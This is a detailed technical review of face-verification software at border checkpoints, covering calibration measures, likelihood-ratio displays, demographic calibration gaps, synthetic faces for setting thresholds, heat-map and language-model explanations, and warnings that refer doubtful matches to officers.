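A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right. To check this, an evaluator sorts test pairs into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of correct decisions in it. Two numbers sum up the gaps. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

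ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) |true shareₘ − stated confidenceₘ|

MCE = the largest |true shareₘ − stated confidenceₘ|

If a system gives 95% to 100 pairs and is right on 90 of them, and gives 70% to another 100 and is right on 68, the gaps are 5 and 2 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, 3.5 points, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the larger gap, 5 points.

Neto and colleagues checked their PIC score, the g / (g + f) above, on five networks and four public photo collections. The average error was at most 2.9 points, but the error in the worst bin was often much larger. In one case it was 55 points, although the average was below 1. That collection had mostly clear frontal photos and very few pairs with middling scores, and the estimates for those pairs were unstable. At a border, most travellers also get clear scores, which keep the average error low,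 but the officer reviews the doubtful ones. An agency should therefore ask for the error among doubtful pairs as well as the average.

A well-calibrated probability can still be useless. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, a screen that shows "99.9% same" for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the officer identify the impostors.

Some measures reward a system for telling the pairs apart as well as for accurate probabilities. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of "same" and y is 1 for a same-person pair and 0 for a different-person pair. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Forensic laboratories use a measure called Cllr, which works on likelihood ratios and so does not depend on the share of impostors in the test:

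Cllr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

A perfect system scores 0, and one that gives every pair a likelihood ratio of 1 scores 1. Because of the logarithm, a few very confident mistakes can make the score much worse.

### Confidence from the distance to the threshold

Facewise did not use the two score curves. According to the appendix by Salehi and colleagues, it took the distance d between the two templates, compared it with the threshold t, divided the difference by a scaling factor k, and read the result off a standard bell curve. In symbols,

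P(same) = Φ((t − d) / k)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. A pair exactly on the threshold always gets 50%.

A pair of images that scores exactly at a strict threshold can be far more likely to show one person than two. Suppose the scores of different-person pairs follow a bell curve, and those of same-person pairs follow another of equal width, centred five standard deviations higher. A threshold that accepts one different-person pair in 1,000 lies 3.09 standard deviations above the centre of the lower curve. A score at that threshold is about 19 times as likely to come from a same-person pair as from a different-person pair (a likelihood ratio, or LR, of 19). In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, a pair with that score therefore has a 95% chance of showing one person. With one impostor per 1,000 travellers, only about one such pair in 19,000 would involve an impostor.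 The agency may still have good reason to reject the pair, but it would be wrong to tell the officer that the chance of a match is 50%.

The simplest confidence measure is the distance between the similarity score and the threshold, |s − t|. Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022) call this "intuitive" confidence in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition* and warn that it may work poorly when the threshold is strict. When Neto and colleagues treated it as a probability, it was wrong by 17 to 44 points on average. They also tested a measure that uses the system's error rate at the threshold nearest to the score, which strongly overstated confidence because an error rate describes all the pairs beyond a threshold rather than the pair the officer is reviewing. A vendor could easily make the same mistake by describing a match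 at a false match rate of one in 1,000 as "99.9% certain".

Knoche and Rigoll start from the score curves instead. They sort a data set's cosine distances into 400 bins, work out the balance of same-person and different-person pairs in each, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

c(d) = L / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀))) + b

The fitting procedure chooses L, k, d₀ and b. Knoche and Rigoll's confidence score, or C-Score, is c(d) when the system answers "same" and 1 − c(d) when it answers "different". They describe it as a probability of being correct that runs from 0.5 to 1, but they do not report a test of its calibration. That range depends on their choosing thresholds that get as many answers right as possible. With the strict threshold in the example above, c would be about 0.95 at the threshold, and a pair that just missed it would appear as "different people, 5% confidence". The 5% would be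 correct with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, but it would puzzle an officer. The curve also reflects the mix of pairs in the data set, and Knoche and Rigoll say that anyone applying it in the field must fit it to separate validation data.

Huber and colleagues ask how stable the score is. They run each photo through the network 100 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, a technique known as dropout. The numbers in the template vary a little from run to run. If Δxᵢ and Δyᵢ are the standard deviations of the i-th number in the two templates x and y, the uncertainty of the score is

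u = √(Σ yᵢ² Δxᵢ² + Σ xᵢ² Δyᵢ²)

To get a confidence for the decision, they replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, δ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(s − t))), and work out how much the uncertainty could move it. The standard rule for combining errors gives

confidence = 1 − α δ (1 − δ) u

(The paper's formula is missing some of the squares this rule requires, presumably because of a misprint.) Confidence falls when the score is near the threshold or when the templates are unstable.

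This confidence measure is not a probability, however. The factor δ(1 − δ) is never more than ¼, so with an uncertainty of 0.04 and α = 5, one of the values Huber and colleagues use, a pair exactly on the threshold gets 95%. They did not test the measure as a probability either. Using three networks and a false match rate of 0.1%, they discarded the least confident pairs and checked whether errors became rarer among the rest. Their measure did slightly better than the plain distance on one photo collection and clearly better on a second, which included artificially degraded images. Such a ranking can help a system choose which cases to refer to a person, but it can't justify showing the officer a percentage.

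Neto and colleagues tested the measure as a probability on a network that estimates its own uncertainties instead of relying on dropout. The average error was 0.9 to 4.4 points, but the worst bins were off by 49 to 91 points. On the same network, the PIC score had an average error of 0.1 to 1.1 points, and its worst bins were off by 4 to 32 points.

Resemblance can also cause a false match even when the score is stable. For example, sharp photos of two sisters can score high on all 100 runs.

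### The same score for different faces

Even an accurate pair of score curves describes an average over everyone in the data. Brown and Russell found that, with one older network, using a single conversion from score to probability for everyone overstated the probability of a match for Asian pairs and understated it for Caucasian pairs.

Their remedy uses the position of the faces among all faces. For two templates z₁ and z₂, they calculate the midpoint m = (z₁ + z₂) / 2 and train a small model on m together with the score. In its simplest version,

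P(same) = σ(w · m + v s + b)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and training sets w, v and b. Two pairs with the same score can now get different probabilities if they lie in different regions. The model does not need anyone's ethnicity.

Brown and Russell tested 24,000 pairs from four ethnic groups. When they used the unadjusted score as a probability, the worst-served group had a Brier score of 0.17 to 0.18 (lower is better). A version of their model that also measures how crowded the region around a pair is reduced this to 0.05 to 0.08. Calibrating each ethnic group separately, using the true labels, gave 0.06 to 0.09, so a pair's position was more useful than its ethnic group for each of the three networks. Their main tests used different pairs for training and testing, but the same people may appear in both, which may make the results look better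 than they should. They also warn that a correction may not work for another camera or population.

Geradts measured the problem in likelihood ratios (LRs). With one calibration for all 18 ancestry groups, the LR averaged over seven systems was too high for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European ones, with about a fivefold gap between the most extreme groups. These figures come from surveillance stills, video and edited everyday scenes. On passport photos, the groups hardly differed. A gate compares a passport photo with a less controlled picture, so its gap is probably somewhere between these two results. One commercial system had a gap of about 2.6-fold on good-quality edited scenes.

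The gap was six- to fifteen-fold in one collection of real photographs and about twofold in a cleaner one. For Asian faces, the likelihood ratio (LR) was too high in the first collection and slightly too low in the second. None of this was visible in the overall Cllr. When the LR is too high for a group, it overstates the evidence that an impostor from that group is genuine, and the officer has less reason to look again. Geradts considers separate calibration for each group impractical, because someone would have to determine every person's group, and it did not improve the overall Cllr. An agency can still require the vendor to report calibration separately for each group and type of image.

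### Setting border thresholds with synthetic faces

All these calculations need pairs of photos already known to show the same person or different people, and privacy law makes real border photos hard to obtain. Apila therefore tested whether synthetic faces could replace them in the context of the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU. EU rules require the system's central matching service to reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.05%, but they do not specify how member states should set the thresholds of their own systems.

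Apila ran EdgeFace on two synthetic image collections and found the threshold that gave each target rate. One collection has document-style and live pictures of 14,889 invented people, and the other shows 10,000 under controlled lighting and poses. The table shows the thresholds for a target rate of 0.05% and the results when Apila used them on other images. A morph is a blend of two people's faces that both might use to travel on one passport.

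| | Document-style and live set | Lighting and pose set | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.518 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| Genuine pairs rejected, real posed photos | 0.00% | 0.66% | 0.08% |
| Morphs accepted as the more similar person | 99.4% | 74.8% | 93.7% |
| Morphs accepted as the less similar person | 63.4% | 7.6% | 29.9% |

On posed photos, the first threshold was about a hundred times stricter than intended. It let through only about 5 different-person pairs in a million, when the target was 5 in 10,000. Apila says the threshold carries over reasonably well, but its strictness did no harm only because the genuine pairs were so easy to match. On the other synthetic collection, the same threshold gave a false match rate of 1.56%, about 31 times the target. On real photos with more varied expressions and lighting, the second threshold rejected 34.5% of genuine pairs, and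 the combined one rejected 19%.

These errors would also affect the displayed confidence. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 is a match under the first threshold and a non-match under the second, and a percentage based on the distance to the threshold would support whichever answer the system gave.

Very low false match rates are hard to set even with real photos, because they depend on the few most similar strangers. Apila used 100 million different-person pairs for each synthetic collection, but the number of people matters more. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) shows that the pairs are not independent, because one person who resembles many others produces many high scores. The paper proves a guarantee for one way of setting a threshold. With m people, the lowest false match rate this method can guarantee without ruling out every match is about 4/m. So 14,889 people are enough to guarantee about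 one in 3,700, and one in a million would take about four million people. A threshold may work at a lower rate than the method can guarantee, but an agency using it would be relying on assumptions about the data.

Geradts had more success with synthetic faces. A calibration built from synthetic surveillance stills gave a Cllr of 0.020 on real surveillance photos of 130 people, compared with 0.018 for a calibration built from those photos themselves. To get this result, Geradts first adjusted each score by comparing the face with 600 synthetic ones. Another version of the adjustment gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1, which Geradts calls unsafe. Geradts could tell which version worked only by testing them on the real photos, which supports Apila's advice to use synthetic data for a first setting and check it on real images from the same kind of checkpoint.

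### Showing two probabilities

If Facewise's two probabilities must sum to 100%, the second adds no information. It may still change how an officer reads the first, since "3% different" draws attention to a possibility the officer might overlook when shown only "97% same". Any benefit would come from the wording, because the second number would not help distinguish impostors from genuine travellers.

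The two likelihoods, g(s) and f(s), don't have to add up to a fixed total, so showing both adds information. Suppose 40 in 1,000 same-person pairs and 4 in 1,000 different-person pairs get scores in a certain range. The LR is 10. It is also 10 if the figures are 4 in 100,000 and 4 in a million, but then the score is very rare for both kinds of pair, and something may be wrong with the image or the camera. The LR and the percentages calculated from it don't show that difference. The officer probably doesn't need to see both likelihoods, though, because the system could use them to raise a warning.

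### Percentage, ratio, words or distance

An agency could describe the low score from the first example, the one ten times likelier for two people, in any of these ways:

| Display | What the officer reads | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, assuming half are impostors | 91% different | Impostors are rare |
| Percentage, assuming one in 1,000 is an impostor | 99% same | The score has raised the risk tenfold |
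| Likelihood ratio | 10 times likelier if these are two people | The chance before the comparison |
| Verbal band | Moderate support for "different" | The number and the limits of the band |
| Distance from the threshold | 0.04 below | How common such scores are for either kind of pair |

The two percentages give opposite impressions, but each is correct under its own assumptions. A screen that shows a percentage without the assumed share of impostors therefore omits the most important figure. Assuming a realistic share also has a drawback, because almost every traveller would get a percentage above 99% for "same", and officers might stop reading it.

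The software can report a likelihood ratio (LR) without guessing what share of travellers are impostors, and the officer can combine it with other evidence. The passport officers in Sydney rejected 86% of fraudulent photos and 6% of valid ones, so a rejection by one of them had an LR of about 14 in favour of "different". Multiplying that by the software's LR of 10 would raise the chance of an impostor from one in 1,000 to about one in eight. This calculation assumes that the officer and the software make independent mistakes, but they don't, because a bad photo can mislead both. The traveller's answers to questions about the journey would be more independent evidence.

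Vendors could supply likelihood ratios if agencies asked for them. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) reports that NIST stopped requiring yes-or-no decisions in its 2012 test of voice recognition systems and asked for likelihood ratios instead.

Few people can do the arithmetic, however. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, asked 329 medical and psychology students to work out the chance that someone with a positive test had a virus. When the information was given as odds and likelihood ratios, 21.6% answered correctly, compared with 36.2% when it was given as counts, such as "8 out of 10 infected individuals". For two positive tests in a row, ratios worked better, with 10.6% correct compared with 4.9% for counts. An officer with a queue is unlikely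 to do better, so the software should do the multiplication.

People disagree about what words for probability mean, even though words look easier to understand than numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% between studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. Grouping scores into bands also creates artificial jumps, because two almost equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a limit. The evidence on how much the format matters is mixed. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, describes an experiment in which the format made no significant difference to lay readers who received a complete expert report, and earlier studies in which it did.

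*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests putting a small table beside the likelihood ratio to show how the result would change several starting odds. A border agency could do this once, in training, using counts like those in the first table above. The screen at the desk could then show a single line: "Among 2,000 travellers with a score like this, expect about 20 impostors if one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor." That line states its assumption and spares the officer any arithmetic, but it is only as accurate as the two score curves behind it, which must come from the agency's own cameras and include lookalikes.

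## Showing reasons for and against a match

An officer who knows that one in a hundred travellers with a certain score is an impostor still has to decide whether the person at the desk is one. The system might help by showing evidence that the faces match, evidence that they don't, and a list of other things that could have produced the same score.

A low score often has an innocent cause, and a high score occasionally has a guilty one:

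| Cause | Effect on the score | What the officer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Lower for a same-person pair | The passport's issue date |
| Head angle or lighting | Lower for a same-person pair | Whether a new picture scores higher |
| New beard | Lower for a same-person pair | The eyes and brow, which a beard doesn't cover |
| Sibling or lookalike | Higher for a different-person pair | The traveller's answers to questions |
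| Photo blended from two faces (a morph) | High for both people | Another official photo of the passport's owner |

In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) tested ArcFace, a standard network, on photo collections that isolate different causes of error. It was right on 99.8% of everyday pairs, 98.0% and 96.0% in two collections with age gaps, 99.3% and 94.5% in two with turned heads, 93.7% with changed facial hair, and 84.4% with difficult lighting. Guessing would get about half right. The collections are hard by design, so the figures don't show which cause of error is most common at a border, but a low score at a badly lit gate would be unsurprising.

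A system can report most of the innocent causes without explaining the score, because it can read the issue date and measure the head angle and brightness. None of these would reveal a sibling. Facewise met the MAST criterion for alternatives by displaying the probability of the opposite answer, which doesn't suggest any cause.

Most research on reasons concerns heat maps, which are overlays that mark the regions of a face that raised or lowered the score.

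### Covering parts of the face

The simplest way to find out whether an eye affects the score is to cover it and compare the faces again. Suppose a pair scores 0.62. If covering one eye lowers the score to 0.50, that eye was evidence for a match. If covering the mouth raises the score to 0.66, the mouth was evidence against one. An occlusion map repeats this across the whole face and colours each region according to the change in score.

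Knoche and Rigoll, who also proposed the C-Score, slide masking squares of three sizes across each photo, five pixels at a time. CorrRISE, the method in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023), places its masks at random. According to *XAIface*, by Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues, the software covers ten random squares at once, records the new score, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then calculates how each pixel's visibility correlates with the score. If the score tends to be higher when a pixel is visible, the map marks that pixel as similar.

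CorrRISE produces a map of similar regions and a map of dissimilar regions for any pair of face images. FV-RISE, another method in the same toolkit, displays only the map that supports the verdict (similar regions after an acceptance, dissimilar regions after a rejection). Showing only one map is the wrong choice for an officer, whose job is to notice when the verdict is mistaken.

Occlusion works on any software that returns a score, so an agency could apply it to a vendor's product without access to its internal workings. But a face with a square over it is an unusual image, and the network may react to the square as well as to the missing eye. Knoche and Rigoll also acknowledge that their maps show only local similarities, not global ones such as skin colour or face shape. Two brothers may resemble each other mainly in face shape, and this kind of map would not show that resemblance.

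### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Gradient maps avoid the thousands of repeat comparisons. A gradient measures how much a result would change if one input changed slightly, and software can calculate it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, call their version xSSAB. It starts from the cosine similarity of two templates x and y. Once the software has scaled both to length 1, the score is a plain sum over their N numbers:

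s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_N y_N

The pair matches if s reaches the threshold t. If every term contributed equally, each would need to be at least t/N for a match. xSSAB therefore counts a term as a reason for a match if it is at least t/N, and as a reason against otherwise.

In a toy template with four numbers and a threshold of 0.40, each term needs 0.10, a quarter of the threshold, to count as an argument for a match. Terms of 0.30, 0.16, 0.06 and −0.04 add up to 0.48, which is a match, with two arguments for it and two against. The 0.06 counts as an argument against even though it raises the score, because four terms of that size would add up to only 0.24.

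The software then switches off the arguments against a match and maps how strongly each pixel affects the arguments for it. It makes a second map with the arguments for a match switched off, subtracts that map from the first, and blurs the result. Green marks similar areas and pink marks dissimilar ones.

The colours depend on the agency's threshold as well as on the faces. If the agency raised the threshold in the toy example to 0.70, each term would need 0.175, so the 0.16 term would count against a match instead of for it. The map would turn pinker even though the photos were the same. xSSAB also discards the sign of each gradient, so a green pixel is one where a change could either strengthen or weaken the arguments for a match. An officer would probably read green as "these parts look the same", which is a stronger claim.

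*Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes a later gradient method that also produces separate similarity and dissimilarity maps.

### Reporting on named parts

A blotchy overlay leaves the officer to work out which features it covers. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, divide the picture into 13 areas, such as the eyes, the nose and the background. They remove the same area from both photos, compare the faces again, and record the change:

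Δ = original score − score without the area

A positive Δ means the area made the faces more alike. The method also removes areas in combination, one after another, because features can matter together even when neither matters much alone. The results can be shown as a bar chart as well as a map, and an officer can check a reason such as "nose: against" on the traveller's face.

Removing a larger area tends to change the score more because of its size alone, so Doh and colleagues give more weight to the Δ of a smaller area. They multiply by this weight once for each photo, which amounts to dividing Δ by the area squared. Suppose removing the eyes lowers the score by 0.12, and removing the cheeks, which are four times as large, lowers it by 0.16. Per unit of area, the eyes matter three times as much as the cheeks. With the squared weight, they appear to matter twelve times as much, so a chart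 like this can exaggerate the importance of small features.

Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues describe a system that compares named parts of the face from the start. It makes a small template for each patch, such as those around the eyes, cheeks and forehead, and passes the templates to a simple classifier whose output is a sum of contributions. An officer could see those contributions directly, without a separate method to estimate them.

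### Testing maps with pasted patches

For a long time researchers judged heat maps by eye. Huber and colleagues built Patch-LFW to measure whether a map shows the true cause of an error. To do this, they created errors whose causes they knew.

The researchers started with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of face photos. Modern networks make few errors on the original photos, so few errors would have unknown causes. To create false non-matches, the researchers took pairs of photos of the same person and pasted 27 small squares from a stranger's photo onto one of the two faces. To create false matches, they took pairs showing different people and pasted squares from one face onto the other. One network had an error rate of 0.3% on the original photos. On the altered photos, it wrongly accepted 43% of different-person pairs and wrongly rejected 65% of same-person pairs.

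Each method then produces its map. The software restores the original pixels, 5% of the picture at a time, starting with the most similar areas on the map if the network classified the pair as a match and the most dissimilar if it classified the pair as a non-match. With a good map, the software restores the pasted squares first, so the errors disappear early. The table gives the area under the curve of remaining errors for two of the four networks, where lower is better.

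| Map | ElasticFace: false matches | ElasticFace: false non-matches | ArcFace: false matches | ArcFace: false non-matches | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (Knoche and Rigoll, three versions) | 1.6–1.8 | 4.8–5.1 | 4.6–6.9 | 5.3–7.8 | 12.4–12.5 |
| xSSAB | 2.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 0.24 |
| xCos, attention map | – | – | 9.3 | 11.6 | 0.11 |
| xCos, similarity map | – | – | 15.3 | 18.7 | 0.11 |
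| Pixels in random order | 4.1 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 17.0 | – |

xCos is an extra module that developers train alongside a network to compare patches. Its similarity map led to the pasted squares less reliably than chance did.

Occlusion was clearly the most accurate method, but about fifty times slower than xSSAB. Twelve seconds per traveller is too long at a gate, though an officer questioning a referred traveller could easily wait that long. Speed therefore seems a poor reason to give that officer a less accurate map.

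Huber and colleagues argue that a method able to explain natural errors should also find artificial ones. That makes Patch-LFW a reasonable minimum test, but methods that look for local causes can pass it easily because its artificial errors come from a pasted square. Natural causes of error such as ageing, bad lighting and family likeness affect the whole face.

Ozturk and colleagues got more mixed results for xSSAB when they tested it on unaltered same-person pairs. The insertion test revealed the regions a map marked as most important first and measured how quickly the similarity score rose. The deletion test removed those regions first and measured how quickly the score fell. On LFW, xSSAB scored 0.660 for insertion, where higher is better, and a random map scored 0.658. For deletion, where lower is better, xSSAB scored 0.481 and the random map 0.658. Removing the regions xSSAB marked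 therefore lowered the similarity score faster than removing random ones, but revealing them raised it hardly any faster. The occlusion maps did much better on both tests, with 0.787 for insertion and 0.282 for deletion.

Ozturk and colleagues propose making the explanation part of the calculation instead. Their network cuts each face into 33 overlapping patches, makes a template for each patch, and averages the templates. Apart from a scaling factor, the similarity score is then exactly the sum of all 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons between a patch of one face and a patch of the other. The network scored 0.822 and 0.199 on the same tests, and its average accuracy over seven photo collections equalled ArcFace's, at 95.1%. This is evidence against the common assumption that an agency must give up accuracy to get a system it can explain.

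### Written reasons from vision-language models

Vision-language models are chatbot-style systems that accept pictures as well as text. Such a model can compare two faces and write a paragraph about why they do or don't match, which is easier to read than a coloured overlay.

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, August 2026) tested four such models on 200,000 pairs from LFW, half of them same-person pairs. Each model returned a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a written justification. A third model then received the output of two models and gave a final score. The study tried twelve combinations of models in four scenarios, which differed in what the third model received. The table shows the combination with the lowest equal error rate in each scenario. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches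 and false non-matches are equally common.

| What the third model received | Equal error rate | Same-person pairs rejected at a false match rate of 0.1% | The same, at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scores | 1.17% | 5.2% | 22.0% |
| B: scores and justifications | 1.22% | 5.2% | 22.0% |
| C: photos and scores | 1.08% | 6.5% | 27.6% |
| D: photos, scores and justifications | 1.06% | 7.2% | 30.5% |
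| Gemma, the best model alone | 1.30% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| MagFace, an ordinary face-matching network | 5.57% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

Estrada-Real and colleagues conclude that their combined system is more accurate than dedicated face-matching networks. It does have a lower equal error rate, but borders use much stricter thresholds. At a false match rate of 0.01%, scenario D rejected almost a third of genuine pairs, while MagFace rejected about one in sixteen.

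The dedicated networks also did suspiciously badly. In tests by Huber and colleagues, four similar networks had equal error rates of 0.2% to 0.5% on LFW, about a tenth of MagFace's rate here. MagFace's rejections barely change between the two strict thresholds, which suggests that a fixed group of pairs failed for some other reason. The software may have cropped the wrong face out of group photos, for example.

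Accuracy differed little between A and B or between C and D, so the written justifications had little effect on it. They had some influence when the first two models disagreed. In scenario B, if one model gave 0.95 and the other 0.00, the third usually favored the low score after processing both justifications. Estrada-Real and colleagues point out that the low score may be wrong.

The confident errors are more worrying for an officer. Gemma gave photos of two different people a score of 0.92 and described the eye shape, nose and mouth as "nearly identical". The researchers rated this justification as specific, grounded in the pictures and consistent with the score. They were probably right, because lookalikes do have similar eyes and noses. A good description of a real resemblance could easily persuade an officer to let an impostor through.

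Some errors were easier to spot. Two models rejected a same-person pair, apparently because of a second person in one photo and a sharply turned head. One of them explained that the faces were of different genders, which an officer could quickly dismiss. In scenario D, Gemma detected from the other models' justifications that they had compared the wrong people in a group photo. But passport photos show one person, so this benefit would be rare at a border.

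Nobody can score these texts automatically, because even when we know whether two faces belong to the same person, there is no agreed answer about which features should have decided it. Estrada-Real and colleagues therefore picked out difficult cases and read the justifications themselves. They looked for references to visible features, concrete detail, real comparison between the two faces and suitable caution, and they also checked for invented attributes. They left the effect on human understanding to future work.

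Training a model specially for the task doesn't remove the problem. The model in *VerLM* (2026) learned from explanations that a language model wrote and human annotators checked, so it learned to write what annotators found acceptable. Giving a general model the face-matching software's answer doesn't remove the problem either. Estrada-Real and colleagues report that Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, found that this made the model more accurate, but that the model still described facial attributes that nobody could verify or that weren't there.

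### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it describes what the software actually did. By Doh and colleagues' definition, changing a feature that a faithful explanation identifies as important should change the model's decision.

An explanation can sound plausible without describing how the system reached its decision. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots explained the results of AdaFace, a separate face-matching network. GPT-4o wrote sensibly about eyebrows, jawlines and the bridge of the nose, and corrected some of AdaFace's errors. But it had no access to AdaFace's calculations, and when it disagreed with AdaFace, it was giving a second opinion rather than AdaFace's reasons. A second opinion may be valuable, but the officer's screen should label it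 as one.

The patch network built by Ozturk and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its explanation is faithful, because its 1,089 comparisons are exactly what produced the score, but people would struggle to understand it because they expect software to compare an eye with an eye. In same-person pairs, the patch most similar to a given patch was in the same position on the other face only 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the photo collection. Turned heads partly explain this, but the figure was below 50% even for mostly frontal photos. An officer would need a simplified picture, and each simplification would make the explanation less faithful.

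One way to catch an unfaithful explanation is to scramble the network's learned values and generate the explanation again. If it looks the same, it never depended on what the network had learned. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) applied this check to a model that analyses faces in video, and the agreement between the old and new explanations fell from 1.0 to slightly below zero. A faithful explanation must pass this test, but an explanation that passes can still be misleading.

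An officer can't tell from a map, even a perfectly faithful one, whether the verdict is right. Ozturk and colleagues found that the eyes and nose typically contributed most in different-person pairs, and that blurring them reduced the score sharply. They saw a similar effect in same-person pairs. A map of two sisters may therefore look much like a map of one woman, with the eyes and nose highlighted in both.

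### Do reasons help people match faces?

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of heat maps or written reasons on how accurately people match faces. Facewise highlighted influential features, but its trial also changed everything else on the screen. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues showed people either a verdict alone or a verdict with a similarity rating, but neither is a reason for or against a match. Knoche and Rigoll listed using their maps to support human reviewers as future work.

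The nearest evidence comes from matching photos of hotel rooms. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied a search tool that helps investigators of human trafficking identify a hotel from a photo. The researchers recruited 54 people and gave some of them a button that displayed a heat map of the regions that made two rooms similar. They found no difference in accuracy or confidence. The main comparison was between 19 people with maps and 26 without, and it excluded seven people who had the button but never used it. With so few people and only four searches each, the study could have missed a small benefit or a small harm.

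Wazzan and colleagues also summarise discouraging results from earlier experiments on other image tasks. In one experiment, explanations made people more confident but did not consistently help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another, maps made people worse at complex tasks that depended on fine distinctions, as face matching does.

Other studies measure which explanations people prefer. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) added text from a language model to their named face parts, and users preferred the result to pixel heat maps. *Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability* describes an experiment in which people chose between maps from FV-RISE and CorrRISE. In Facewise, officers rated the full screen more highly without becoming significantly more accurate, which is a good reason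 not to rely on such preferences.

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) uses a better design for a related task, judging whether a face is computer-generated. It compares four screens: no help, the AI's verdict, its heat map, and both. Running the same comparison with passport photos, including many lookalikes, would show what the heat map adds to the verdict. Until then, an agency has no evidence that a heat map would help its officers, and some reason to fear that it would make false matches more convincing.

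### What developers and auditors can do with them

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that the tools were never meant only for officers. Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainability Protocol and Methods (v2)* that explanations can be used to debug a model, check it for bias and decide whether it suits a real application. *Deep Face Algorithms*, a survey of the field, includes a user study on how useful the methods are to AI practitioners.

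Unlike an officer, developers and auditors know which answers were wrong, can look at thousands of maps, and have no travellers waiting. If the maps for false matches keep highlighting spectacle frames, a developer can add training photos of people with and without glasses. The demonstrator by Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues lets a user compress a photo or apply a beauty filter and see how the verdict and the map change. An auditor could use something similar to measure how much compression a system tolerates before it starts rejecting genuine travellers. The warning from Galdi and colleagues still applies to experts, who can also be misled when a method explains a network using a simpler model that approximates it poorly.

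Officers could still use some of what developers learn this way. On the photos with changed beards and moustaches, Ozturk and colleagues found that a large patch from the top of the face was enough to classify 93.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 81.0% for one from a lower corner. An agency could test whether officers also do better when they concentrate on the upper face of a traveller with a new beard. If so, the agency could teach them this once, in training, without drawing a map for every traveller.

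## Warning the officer when the system is unsure

An officer has to study a heat map or a percentage for every traveller, whereas a warning can appear only for the few whose result is doubtful. Engineers call this a reject option, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the theory back to work by Chow in 1970. A reject option makes a system more reliable only if the system can rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. Face-matching software can flag some of its errors this way, but not most of the false matches that people find hardest to spot.

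### What sets off a warning

The simplest trigger for a warning is a score close to the threshold. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, point out that the system is more likely to be wrong about a pair of faces that scores near the threshold than about one that scores far from it. At a passport gate, travellers who score just below the threshold go to an officer anyway. A warning therefore adds something only if it also covers scores just above the threshold, where the gate would otherwise open.

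A poor image can also trigger a warning. Software can measure how far the head is turned, whether the eyes are open, whether the face is too bright or too dark, and how many faces are in the picture. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) found that every algorithm submitted to NIST had some success at measuring such defects. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) describes the task as answering "How is this photo bad?" An officer can act on an answer such as "head turned left" more easily than on an overall quality score.

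Warnings about image quality mostly concern genuine travellers, because bad pictures, such as overexposed ones, cause only a few false matches. *NIST Quality Evaluations* (Grother, 2021) therefore recommends testing quality tools on how well they predict false non-matches.

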